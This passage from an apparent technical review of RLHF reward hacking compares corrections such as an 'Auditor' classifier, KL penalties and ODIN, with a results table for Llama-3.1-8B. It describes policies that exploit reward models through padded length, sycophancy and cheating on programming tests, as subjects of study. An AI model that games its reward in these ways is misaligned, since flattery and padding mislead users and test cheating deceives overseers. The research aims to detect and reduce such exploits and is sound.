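where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine. They set γ to 2 for length and sycophancy. In a test on high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. At those values, a genuine answer keeps 79% of its reward and an exploit keeps 4%.

An Auditor trained on sycophancy worked fairly well on length bias, and vice versa. The sycophancy Auditor cut average length from 347 tokens to 178, close to the 162 that the length Auditor achieved. The length Auditor cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, while the sycophancy Auditor cut it to 38.4%.

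Beigi and colleagues conclude that the two exploits look similar inside the reward model. But since the Hacker wrote all of the Auditor's negative examples, the Auditor may instead have learned to recognize any heavily optimized text. Transfer to and from a third exploit, cheating on programming tests, was weaker, so the Auditor can't have been entirely general.

These results are compatible with the Reddit finding because the Hacker's long answers were padded, whereas the longer Reddit replies often disagreed with the poster. An Auditor that recognizes padding could leave a long, honest reply unpenalized, but a per-token penalty applies to every long reply. The link between length and sycophancy may therefore change direction with the prompts and the correction method, so a developer would have to measure it each time.

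### What a tighter KL penalty changes

Tightening the KL penalty doesn't single out a trait, so it avoids the kind of substitution in the opening example. With the length bonus in place, raising β from 1 to 4 reduced both length and confidence, but the reward still gave points for both, and both stayed above the reference model's rate.

A larger β also limits the side effects of a correction. Removing the length bonus raised confidence by 12 percentage points at β = 1 and by 4 points at β = 4.

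A correction that shrinks the rewards also tightens the KL constraint. But Lamparth and colleagues show that if a bonus had been offsetting others, removing it can increase the spread of rewards and so loosen the constraint. They recommend reporting the spread before and after the correction, because a change in some other trait might result from the change in spread alone.

Their GRPO experiment can't show how much a tighter penalty would have helped, because β was 0.02 in every run. They plot the KL divergence only to confirm that the policies didn't collapse. A very large β without a length penalty would have kept the policy near the starting model's 192 tokens and 56% accuracy on TriviaQA. That is no worse than the policies trained at α = 4, which averaged 188 tokens and 52%, although the difference in accuracy could be chance. A very large β would also have prevented any improvement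 in ordinary chat answers, which they didn't measure.

Beigi and colleagues measured both biases under a KL penalty. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy and helpfulness results come from one experiment, and the length and ROUGE-L results come from another. ROUGE-L measures overlap with reference summaries.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | ROUGE-L |
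|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 22.8 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 24.1 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 23.5 |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 24.3 |
| Adversarially trained reward model | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 24.1 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 25.0 |

The KL penalty removed 41% of the increase in sycophancy but 26% of the gain in helpfulness. The Auditor did better, removing 93% of the increase and only 2% of the gain. The adversarially trained reward model also beat the KL penalty on both sycophancy and helpfulness. On length, the KL penalty removed 40% of the increase and 46% of the gain in ROUGE-L. ODIN, which was designed for length, clearly beat the KL penalty on length but reduced sycophancy further only by giving up more helpfulness. The other two models trained, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, showed the same pattern.

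Beigi and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a KL penalty restrains all of the policy's output, though only part of it was exploitative by the end of ordinary PPO training, about 26% for sycophancy and 40% for length. To bring sycophancy down to the Auditor's 36.4%, a KL penalty would probably have to keep the policy close to the starting model, whose helpfulness was only 44.8. They report only one KL setting, however, so we can't see the whole tradeoff. The KL penalty didn't reduce the win rate against the starting model, which was 62.8% with the penalty and 62.3% for PPO without it.

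The Auditor learns what a genuine answer looks like from answers that people preferred, so it may miss failures that come from the preference data itself, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. If raters honestly like being agreed with, the Auditor may classify agreement as genuine quality. The researchers also didn't measure confidence, so we don't know whether their policies became more overconfident as their answers became shorter and less sycophantic.
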